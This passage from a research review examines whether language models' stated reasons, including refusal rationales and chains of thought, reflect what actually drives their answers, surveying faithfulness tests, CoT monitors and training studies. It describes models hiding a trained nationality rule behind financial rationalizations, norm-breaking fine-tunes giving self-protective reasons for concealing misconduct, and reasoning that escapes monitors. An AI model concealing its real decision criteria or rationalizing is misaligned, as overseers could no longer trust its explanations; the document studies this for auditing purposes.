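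A drift check should therefore give both versions background information in the same way. If the old chatbot found the man's profile in his message and the new one fetches it with a tool, the new one may stop mentioning the profile even though it affects the answer as much as before.

### Contradictions without a hint

Hint tests are artificial, since few people tell a chatbot what a Stanford professor thinks. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where a consistent model has to answer yes to one and no to the other.

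Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 replies when asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. In the example the paper prints, its stated reason was that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. That reason implies that the salt flat is south of the river. But the model also answered no in 126 of 200 replies when asked that reversed question, this time on the ground that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Either argument might seem plausible alone, but together they look like justifications for an answer the model was already likely to give.

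Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its overall bias on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, but these fell after the team removed more of the ambiguous questions.

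Differences in recall may explain some of these cases. When a question is reversed, the model may recall a different release date for a film and reason from that date, so its stated reasons could still be the ones that produced each answer. But in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs showed a change of argument with no such change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain.

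The method works because one of the two answers has to be wrong. Refusals can seldom be checked this way. For example, a model could give any of several good reasons for declining to write a false job reference without contradicting itself.

### Does the rationale mention what mattered?

Counterfactual tests generalize the hint test by using almost any word as the cue. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small models to answer questions and explain their answers. They then searched for words that changed an answer when inserted into the question. If the new explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted it as unfaithful.

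One of the tasks was entailment. Given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, a model judged that the description "a tall person in a suit" might or might not be true, explaining that not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

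In the worst setups for three sets of questions, the test found unfaithful explanations for 37%, 52% and 59% of the questions. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The test covers only answers that an insertion changed, and a better search would find more such answers. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence.

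*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes two flaws in this test. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The test also counts a word as important if it raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, because the preferred answer changes, but not if the word raises it from 1% to 49%.

Their remedy is to measure how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance that also served to compare the old and new reasons, and to ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The score is the correlation between the two:

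CCT = [(T_mentioned − T_unmentioned) / s] × √(m(n − m)) / n

Here n is the number of insertions, m is the number that the explanations mention, T_mentioned and T_unmentioned are the average shifts for the words they do and don't mention, and s is the standard deviation of all the shifts. Suppose four words shift the probabilities by 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, the score is 0.97. If they mention the first and third, it is 0.16. If they mention all four, the correlation is undefined, so repeating the question no longer produces a high score.

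The choice of score can change which explanations look most faithful. When the largest Llama 2 model answered before explaining, its explanations for a set of common-sense questions looked the most faithful of three sets on the original test, with only 24% of the relevant ones failing. But the same explanations had the lowest correlation of the three sets, 0.083. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned nearly every inserted word whether it mattered or not.

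The same applies to refusals. If a chatbot lists deception, the law, blame and company policy every time it refuses, it will rarely omit the true cause, but readers can't tell from the list which one it was. An update that only makes the stated reasons longer could therefore seem to make them more faithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models in a follow-up, *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. They found that explanation length often accounted for the differences in faithfulness between models with and without instruction training, though larger models consistently scored higher. They also simplified the score by recording only whether the answer changed, so testers don't need the model's probabilities. The simpler version accounts for 92% of the variance in the original correlation.

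In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each of ten models classify a text and then make a small edit intended to reverse its own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence first, its edits were closer to what human annotators considered important, but they reversed the classification less often. Similarly, asking a chatbot to carefully state its main reason for refusing may produce a reason that people find sensible but that has less to do with the refusal.

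### Why a rationale can still be useful

None of this makes rationales worthless. A reader may not need a complete account of the causes if the rationale is a decent guide to what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured exactly that. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer and explain yes-or-no questions, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer to a similar question in which at most two details differed, such as the patient's age. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

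NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, and the score is 0.25.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The questions came from real data rather than random insertions, so they differed in ways a user might care about. Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because researchers learn nothing when a model ignores the hint. That worry may be premature, since answers in Gema and colleagues' experiments followed the user's preference about half the time.

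Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell for every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, but the other model's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

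The average also includes misleading explanations, with between 5% and 15% leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Moral dilemmas like this one had the lowest normalized gain of the seven types of question, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Refusals on ethical grounds are probably more like these dilemmas than like diabetes predictions.

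#### Reasoning the model can't do without

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, defends chains of thought on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But if the hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to do those steps somewhere, and they are likely to show in the chain of thought.

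METR gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, with clues to the answers that ranged from trivial to complicated. Under its relaxed standard, a chain of thought was faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. A model that falsely claimed to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 would pass, because its reasoning shows the calculation. In 21,272 replies where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found three plausible failures.

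METR also built a detector and gave it the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the replies that used the clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, which the models often failed to mention, so an unfaithful chain of thought could still show that the model had used a clue.

These figures are impressive, but the conditions helped. METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and a right answer to a problem too hard for the model probably stands out. The monitor that Gema and colleagues used to spot answers tailored to a user's preference scored only 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5, and giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02. Tailoring an opinion may not require written reasoning, and declining to write a false letter does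 not, so METR's result is less reassuring about refusals than about elaborate plans.

#### Faithful without mentioning the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit something, but what it includes may still be accurate.

They offer two kinds of evidence. If a model sometimes mentions the hint, more samples should bring it out. With n replies that switched to the hinted answer, of which c mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k replies mentions it is

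faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 20 replies mention the hint, a reader of one reply has a 10% chance of seeing it, and a reader of ten has a 76% chance. For the professor's suggestion, the figure for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, approached 0.9 with 16 replies, although two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly helped the small models.

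Their other evidence concerns whether the written reasoning did any work. They separate two ways in which a hint can raise the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the question, x_h is the question with the hint, and c and c_h are the chains of thought the model writes without and with the hint. The indirect effect is the change in p when c_h replaces c after x. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the reasoning alone has raised it by 25 percentage points. With the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

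So the reasoning helped produce the answer. But a reader who sees only that reasoning will learn the arguments for the answer and nothing about the professor, without whom the model would have argued for a different one. The judge that checked whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though the results of two related tests held up among replies that contained none of the hint's words.

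Sampling both versions of the model many times, as a drift check does anyway, should reveal some of the reasons that a single reply omits. The argument about indirect effects helps less, because in most refusals the model refuses before it explains why, so the explanation can't have produced the refusal.

In a 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and are less expressive than its stated reasoning. Recent evidence supports this at least in part. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped an AI agent predict how a change to the prompt would affect the model's behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone.

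### Every cause, or a good prediction?

Both sides could accept nearly all of these results. They disagree about whether a rationale has to name every cause of the answer or only help someone predict what the model will do.

When the chatbot turns down a journalist and cites the employer, its rationale fails the demanding standard because it omits the one fact that made the difference, which is that the user is a journalist. Under the predictive standard, the result depends on the next request. The rationale correctly predicts that the chatbot will refuse to write a false training certificate for the same journalist, but it wrongly predicts that the chatbot will refuse to write the original letter for a plumber.

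The score therefore depends on which follow-up questions the tester chooses, so a single model could easily do fairly well on one test and badly on another. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure depends on this choice. Explanations do fairly well on their questions, which differ in ordinary details, but badly on hint tests, which vary the one detail that the researcher expects the model to leave out.

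The right standard depends on the use. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will treat typical requests can reasonably accept stated reasons that only predict its answers. That isn't enough for finding a hidden bias, because such reasons can leave the bias out. A drift check often has to serve both purposes. Training may also change how faithful the stated reasons are, so anyone running the check shouldn't assume that the two versions are equally faithful.

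### Testing the cause of a refusal

Before claiming that the cause of a model's refusals has changed, and not only its stated reasons, the tester needs to change the supposed cause and see whether the refusals change.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a short function for generating random numbers returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. An AI agent proposed that the function's input names, "max" and "min", might be causing the error because they suggest a range. The error appeared in 26 of 30 replies with those names and in 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b". The team treats only such measured changes as established, not the agent's written explanations, however convincing they are.

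For the job reference, the tester could write one request that removes the deception and another that removes the risk of blame, then send each to both versions of the model 30 times. These requests test whether the model stops declining when its stated reason no longer applies, while the follow-up requests described earlier tested whether it declines wherever that reason applies. The figures are invented.

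| Request | Old version declines | New version declines |
|---|---|---|
| The original letter | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The employer knows the letter is fictional | 2 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Nobody could trace the letter to the chatbot | 29 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

In these results, the stated reasons and the behaviour changed together, so the tester could fairly conclude that the new version declines because of something close to the risk of blame. If its figures had matched the old version's, it would still be responding to the deception, even though its stated reasons cited blame.

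If either concern is enough by itself to make the chatbot decline, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the tester also needs a request that removes both. An edit can also change more than the tester intended. For example, if the employer knows that the letter is fictional, the chatbot also has less to be blamed for. It helps to write several versions of each edit and check whether they give the same result.

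### Auditing reasons that came afterwards

Stated reasons can be worth checking even if no one has shown that they are faithful. People hold institutions to their stated reasons without knowing what went on in anyone's head. When a council rejects a planning application because the building would block a neighbour's light, the applicant can dispute the measurements or point to a taller building that the council approved next door. The appeal is the same even if the councillors decided first and found the reason later.

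The reason a chatbot gives for refusing a request can affect what the user does next. Suppose a man asks for a false job reference. If the chatbot says the letter would deceive the employer, he might ask for help describing the experience he does have. If it says it could be blamed for the letter, he might offer to sign a waiver. A developer is responsible for what its product tells people, and an update that changes the reasons given to millions of users is worth knowing about, even if nothing else has changed.

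An auditor can check whether a stated reason is true, whether it supports the decision, and whether the model applies it to similar requests, all without access to the model's inner workings. A reason that fails any of these checks can fairly be criticized, but passing them all doesn't show that it produced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one, which seems true of refusals too. If a chatbot cites only the risk to itself, it has given a poor reason, whatever caused the refusal. Citing the employer is better, but the chatbot might still be refusing because the request came from a journalist.

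## What happens to stated reasons when training changes the model?

The updates to the job-reference chatbot are invented, but researchers have trained real models to behave differently and then examined the reasons they gave. Some models changed their reasons along with their behaviour, while one adopted a crude new rule and never gave it as a reason. None of these experiments used an entailment check, which raises the question of what one would have found.

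### Reasons and behaviour that changed together

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned norm-following and norm-breaking versions of LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. The data came from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations from Reddit, each with a short rule about right and wrong. The norm-following versions learned from the original rules on fairness and cheating. For the norm-breaking versions, GPT-5 mini wrote an opposite rule and action for every situation.

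The team then gave 100 dilemmas to the unmodified models and the fine-tuned versions. In half of them, the model is a personal assistant that discovers a secret the user is keeping from a partner, such as a hidden addiction. In the other half, it is an administrator that sees an unqualified person favoured over a qualified one. The model must decide whether to reveal what it knows and give a rationale. The team tested the models under three system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. One was neutral, one demanded radical honesty, and one demanded loyalty and self-preservation.

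Two of the researchers sorted 180 rationales per model into rule-following, moral principle, self-interest and confusion, without knowing which version or prompt each came from. Under the neutral prompt, 40% of the unmodified LLaMA's rationales fell under rule-following and another 40% under moral principle. After norm-breaking training, 85% of its rationales fell under self-interest.

The 180 rationales cover nine combinations of version and prompt, so 85% is about 17 of 20. That is far above the roughly 4 self-interested rationales from the unmodified LLaMA, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But all 100 dilemmas are variations on two stories, so the result is weak evidence of how LLaMA would explain itself in other situations.

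Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its rationales still appealed to moral principles after norm-breaking training. About 65% of Pixtral's rationales were self-interested after training, but more than half of the unmodified model's rationales were confused or contradictory, so there was no clear set of old reasons to compare the new ones with.

In a separate test, each version wrote a rule and an action for 1,819 new situations. A judge model rated 91.5% of the unmodified LLaMA's replies as correct by the original rules, but only 36.4% after norm-breaking training. Qwen's score fell from 95.1% to 49.7%, even though most of its reasons in the dilemmas still appealed to moral principles. Nearly all of LLaMA's wrong replies paired a wrong rule with an action that fitted it, so a tester who checked only whether the reason supported the action would have missed nearly all of them.

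The system prompt could matter as much as the training. Under the honesty prompt, every LLaMA rationale appealed to moral principles, even those from the norm-breaking version. Under the loyalty prompt, 85% of the unmodified LLaMA's rationales were self-interested. A tester who controls the system prompt should try more than one, because the unmodified and norm-breaking LLaMAs would have looked alike under the honesty prompt alone.

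### Was it really self-interest?

The study defines safety inconsistently. In its method section, keeping the secret is the safety goal and revealing it is potentially harmful. In its results, the unmodified LLaMA reveals secrets, and the study counts the norm-breaking version's decision to keep them as a departure from safety. By the method section's definition, norm-breaking training made LLaMA safer. The model's stated reasons clearly changed, but whether they got worse depends on which definition is used.

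"Self-interest" is also a very broad category. In one dilemma, the user, Dave, is secretly mining cryptocurrency at work. The norm-breaking LLaMA covers for him, citing his privacy and the risk of disciplinary action. Nguyen and colleagues classify this reasoning as self-interest because their coding guide lists "protect the user" as a sign of it, although Dave is the one who benefits.

An entailment check could have put these reasons into different groups, because "telling them would get Dave into trouble" does not entail "telling them would get me into trouble". The tester could then have counted how many of the 17 rationales were about the model itself.

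An entailment check could also have shown where little had changed. In another dilemma, both the unmodified and the norm-breaking Qwen hide that executives protected a money-laundering account. The unmodified version says that disclosure would breach confidentiality, expose the organization to legal liability and undermine the audit. The norm-breaking version also cites confidentiality, and says that disclosure could bring legal liability or damage the organization's reputation. A judge should find that the claim about liability has become slightly broader and the claim about the audit is gone. The researchers label both responses as self-interest.

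This study deliberately taught the model new reasons. Its instructions to GPT-5 mini called for rules that justify behaviour as "strategic self-protection or reputation management". The word "protect" appears 1,536 times in the norm-breaking data and "reputation" 1,303 times, while both are nearly absent from the norm-following data. LLaMA did carry these justifications over from Reddit situations to dilemmas about its own job. But an ordinary update may not be intended to teach new reasons, and this experiment can't show how often they appear when nobody intends to teach them.

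### A rule the reasons never mention

In 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, to decide loan applications by nationality. They invented applicants with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote its reasoning before its recommendation, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

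The model learned the rule in about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of its replies before training and 43.9% after, mostly in a recap of the applicant's details.

The model gave financial reasons instead, and adjusted them to fit its decision. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 a year, spent $64,355 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The model approved the loan when he was Canadian, writing that the small deficit was no major concern, but rejected him when he was American, treating the same deficit as a serious risk.

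The model probably did not mention nationality because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. The original model did not argue from nationality, so training had no such argument to reward. The researchers also tried more defensible criteria, such as education. The model learned nearly all of them, but the rate at which it cited them changed only modestly. It tended to cite a criterion more often after training if citing it had correlated with correct recommendations before training. These results are preliminary, partly because it is hard to define when reasoning really uses a criterion.

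An entailment check comparing the two versions' reasons for the same applicants would probably not have been enough to catch the new rule. Many recommendations changed, which any test of outcomes would show. Where the recommendation stayed the same, both versions would likely mention a steady job or a small loan. The judge might detect that the new version weighed some deficits more or less heavily, but nothing in the text would point to nationality.

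Comparing the new version's replies with each other would work better. "The deficit is no major concern" contradicts "the deficit is a serious risk", so a judge given both replies about the administrator should flag them. But the tester would have to think of changing the administrator's nationality.

Testers can avoid that guess by using the follow-up requests described earlier. Suppose the new version approves a Canadian applicant and says that a small deficit matters little for someone with a steady job. The tester writes twenty more applications where this reason applies and varies the other details, including nationality. If the model followed its stated reason, it would approve all twenty. If it rejects the Americans instead, the tester can discover this by looking for what the rejected applicants have in common. The tester should also give the old version the same applications for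 comparison.

### Did the written reasoning matter?

The researchers also tested whether nationality affected the recommendation directly or through the written reasoning. They took 1,200 replies whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application and kept the reasoning word for word. The model then gave its recommendation again, and about 85% stayed the same. So the model mostly followed its written reasoning, and nationality seems to have influenced the recommendations mainly by slanting that reasoning.

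A critic accepted the number but doubted that it meant much. The critic suggested that the model might in effect decide before it starts to write, produce a rationalization, and then read the decision from the rationalization because that is easier than finding the one word in the application that gives the nationality. Nothing in training discouraged this, because the reasoning and the nationality always indicated the same decision. The critic expected that with longer or more varied training, the model would come to rely on the nationality alone. The researchers largely agreed that the reasoning stored the decision, but replied that the model could have learned to ignore the reasoning and had not.

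Another commenter noted that the reasoning often ends by nearly stating the recommendation, for instance by saying the applicant is "likely to repay the loan on time", so 85% looks low. In follow-up tests, the recommendation stayed the same 75% of the time when the model could add to the old reasoning and about 37% of the time when the researchers deleted the second half of it. In one reply, the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and switched from rejecting to accepting. The decision seems to develop over the course of the reasoning, and when enough of the reasoning is removed, the nationality in the application usually determines the recommendation.

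Nobody has tested the critic's prediction about longer training. On either account, though, someone who reads the reasoning learns nothing about nationality. The model's task didn't require reasoning, so these results don't conflict with METR's finding that models show their reasoning when they need it to do the task.

### Explanations that kept up with the behaviour

The most encouraging results come from models trained to explain themselves. *Introspective Coupling* gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanation is easy to find by removing the hint and asking again. The study fine-tuned the model on explanations that were correct for the original model.

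This training also changed some of the model's answers, so some of the explanations it was learning from no longer matched its behavior. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training label is that the answer would change to B without the hint. After training, the model answers B either way, so the label is now wrong. Does the model repeat the label or describe what it now does?

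The team calls the second result "Self > Orig", meaning that the explanations match the model's own current behaviour better than the original model's. It occurred when the training also held the model's answers close to the original ones. The quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_explanation + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

where L_explanation is the error on the explanations and KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The second term is called regularization, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 1, the model's answers both with and without the hint still matched the original in about 86% of cases, and its explanations favoured its current behaviour. With λ = 0, the match fell to about 54%, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

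The informative cases are those where the original and current behaviour call for different explanations. In these cases, the regularized model described its own behaviour 79% of the time on the questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63% on refusals. The refusal task, which had the weakest result, is the closest of the three to the job reference. It asked whether the model would still refuse, or still help, if the prompt did not give the user a particular role, such as fiction writer.

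In another experiment, the team rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. When 70% or more matched, the explanations followed that behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither the current model nor the original. This threshold may not hold generally. Labels from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen trained on them still explained its own behaviour more accurately than it reproduced them, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The team also found evidence against its account when it varied the learning rate.

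#### Adding other training data

Two further tests are closer to an ordinary update, because other data changed the model's behaviour while the explanation training continued. In the first, the model learned answers to nonsense questions but saw no explanations for them. Afterwards it correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to those questions and 79.8% of its answers to new nonsense questions. A version that had never seen nonsense questions explained this model's answers only at chance level.

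The second test used more realistic data, such as real chatbot conversations, warm replies that make a model more inclined to agree with users, and direct refusals of harmful requests. In all four combinations the team tried, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted the new behaviour better than explanations from a version without the extra data did.

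*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and their predictions were closer to the training target when that behaviour had changed less. The models' self-reports improved on a test about discrimination, but so did a forecast based only on how other models behave. Part of the gain therefore came from the models' behaviour becoming more typical, though for the main type of training some gain remained after subtracting this. *Introspective Coupling* ruled out a similar explanation by training a fresh copy of the original model to explain the changed one. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, less often than the changed model was about itself.

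These explanations are also much narrower than a rationale, since "The response would change to B" predicts an answer but doesn't explain why the hint mattered. Testers can't rely on an ordinary model for such predictions either. Without the special training, the model got only 14% to 18% of them right, even with examples in the prompt. If a model refuses nearly every request in the training set, it can learn to predict "would not change" every time.

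Still, a short prediction can cover what free-text reasons tend to leave out. The tester can ask, "Would you have written this letter for someone who isn't a journalist?" This question covers the fact that the earlier chatbot omitted, and the tester can check the reply by sending the letter request again without the profile.

### Can a changed model describe its own change?

Kaplan chose not to ask a model whether it had drifted, because the weights that might have changed would also produce the answer. If an update alters both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, the model has no unaltered record of its earlier state to compare against.

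*Introspective Coupling* suggests that sharing weights can also help. Copying internal activity from one question to another changed the model's answer and its explanation at largely the same places in the model (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 without regularization). If the same internal machinery produces both, a change in one can carry over to the other. But this result came after training designed for the purpose, and the researchers knew the explanations were right only because they had removed the hints and checked.

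Kaplan's objection holds against relying on a model's stated reasons. The loan model's stated reasons would be poor evidence of the rule it followed, since they never included nationality, and the written reasoning in Kaplan's experiment showed little sign of the drift.

A drift check is less exposed to the objection because both versions only have to say why they decline the letter, and the comparison happens outside the model. But the new reasons still come from the new weights, so the check will also register drift if an update changes how the chatbot reports its reasons without changing its refusals.

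### Training can change how much the reasoning reveals

There is evidence that this kind of change happens in both directions. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format. During training, its accuracy rose, but its final answers agreed less and less with its chain of thought. In tests that inserted a misleading start to the reasoning, models sometimes argued for a wrong answer and then gave the correct one.

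Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness, but they measure only whether the reasoning and the answer reach the same conclusion. A rationale can pass that test and still leave out the real cause, as the loan model's did. Adding a reward for agreement restored the match between reasoning and answer, but the model risked falling back on shortcuts when the reward was combined with training on misleading captions.

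Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found an improvement instead. They trained two small reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and proper format, then tested whether another model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The table gives the average change.

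| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except following instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the real improvement. The effect was also not universal, since training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning on code questions less informative. Better performance on the tasks did not reliably come with more revealing reasoning.

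Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied replies and more attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on reasoning. Models can therefore mention hints more often without their reasoning having more influence on their answers. The results of Xiong and colleagues are also compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, since a model might disclose more hints while its conclusions agree less often with its answers.

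Developers can also train directly for more revealing reasoning, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) did with a special training objective. On safety tests, its models' reasoning became easier to monitor and shorter, so longer reasoning does not explain the gain there. Removing copies of the final answer from the reasoning made hardly any difference.

These effects can mislead a drift check. Suppose both versions of the chatbot refuse users because they are journalists, but only the new version states this reason, since the update taught it to mention more of what is in the prompt. The check would report a new reason for refusing, even though the old version refused for the same reason without stating it. A reason could also disappear from the text while still causing the refusals. To distinguish these cases from a real change of cause, the tester has to remove the profile and see whether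 each version still refuses.

### Changes in stance and in evidence

Other researchers have tracked models through training without examining the models' stated reasons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many checkpoints, with five replies to each question. GPT-4o rated each reply for support, opposition and neutrality toward the topic. The researchers define drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints.

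Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. When a small Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training steps. With synthetic examples, the share of neutral replies barely changed, while the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points.

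Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to take much the same stance, so the model gets little signal to change its own. Even so, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the team built a dataset in which the two replies took contrasting stances, preference training did reshape the model's stances.

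The same may be true of reasons. If the preferred and rejected refusals in a dataset both cite the deceived employer, preference training probably won't replace that concern with blame. We can't infer this from stances alone, because a model could oppose a policy first for its cost and later for its unfairness. But the study is grounds for sampling reasons at several checkpoints, particularly early ones.

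Dhayalkar proposes a way to find when the evidence behind a small classifier's predictions stabilizes during training. After each pass through the training data, he ranks the input words by how much they contribute to the prediction. He measures drift as one minus the correlation between successive rankings, and counts the evidence as stable from the first pass at which the average of two successive drift values is no higher than the median drift for the whole run.

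Every run settled at pass 3 of 5, but the definition of settling nearly guarantees this. Five passes give four drift values, and if these fall steadily, their median is the average of the second and third. The formula then gives 3 whether the drift has almost stopped or is still large. A threshold based on a null test would be more informative.

### Comparing reasons does not explain the change

A check may find that fewer of a chatbot's refusals cite deception and more cite blame, but this finding describes the change without explaining it. Ciaperoni and colleagues make a related point about all methods for explaining models. In their example, an update makes a medical assistant much less likely to tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help. Examining the new version might show that words such as "mild" and "wait" affect its advice, but if they had the same effect before the update,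 they can't account for the difference. The explanation has to concern what changed, for instance that "chest pain" now has less effect on the advice than it did before.

They also ask for evidence that the training caused the change. The finding should hold across paraphrases and in comparison with a placebo, such as a control fine-tune, and the explanation should make a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

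By that standard, a table of old and new reasons is a starting point. The change in the job reference example has several possible explanations. The new training data may contain many replies about legal liability, the provider may have added a warning about liability to the system prompt, or concern about blame may have influenced the chatbot's replies all along and only recently appeared in its stated reasons. All three could produce the same drift score.

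Nguyen and colleagues tried to trace LLaMA's new reasons back to the training data by comparing vocabulary. The frequency of certain keywords in the norm-breaking models' replies correlated strongly with their frequency in the training data (0.81 to 0.90). But the phrases that best distinguished norm-breaking from norm-following text ranked in roughly the opposite order in the data and in the replies (a correlation of about −0.7). They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the norms from that of GPT-5 mini's writing style.

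An experiment could establish more than a comparison of vocabulary can. The researchers could fine-tune one copy of LLaMA on the norm-breaking actions with their self-protective justifications, and another on the same actions with different justifications or none. If only the first copy began to cite reputation, the justifications in the data would be the likely cause. If both did, the actions alone would be enough to change the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues used much the same design in their experiment, but they measured misconduct instead of stated reasons.

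## How are these checks validated?

A drift check can fail in three ways. The entailment judge may misclassify pairs of reasons. The check as a whole may miss a change in the reasons or report one that never happened. A tester may also take the score as evidence of what produces a model's answers, when it reflects only what the model writes. Each failure needs its own test, because the check can mislead even when the judge classifies every pair correctly.

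### Does the judge read pairs correctly?

Early evidence about entailment judges was discouraging. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six small classifiers trained for natural language inference. They took sentence pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly and used a language model to reword the second sentence in five ways. They kept only the rewordings that the same classifier labelled as equivalent to the original. For example, a sentence about beads of perspiration on a man's brow entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face".

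At least one of the five rewordings changed the verdict for 12.9% of pairs from the collection used to train the classifiers, and for 23.7% of pairs from other collections. About half of the changes in the first group, and two-thirds in the second, also counted under a stricter measure that ignores moves from entailment or contradiction to neutral. Bad paraphrases explain very few of the changes, since two people who read 100 of the rewordings found 99% of them equivalent to the originals.

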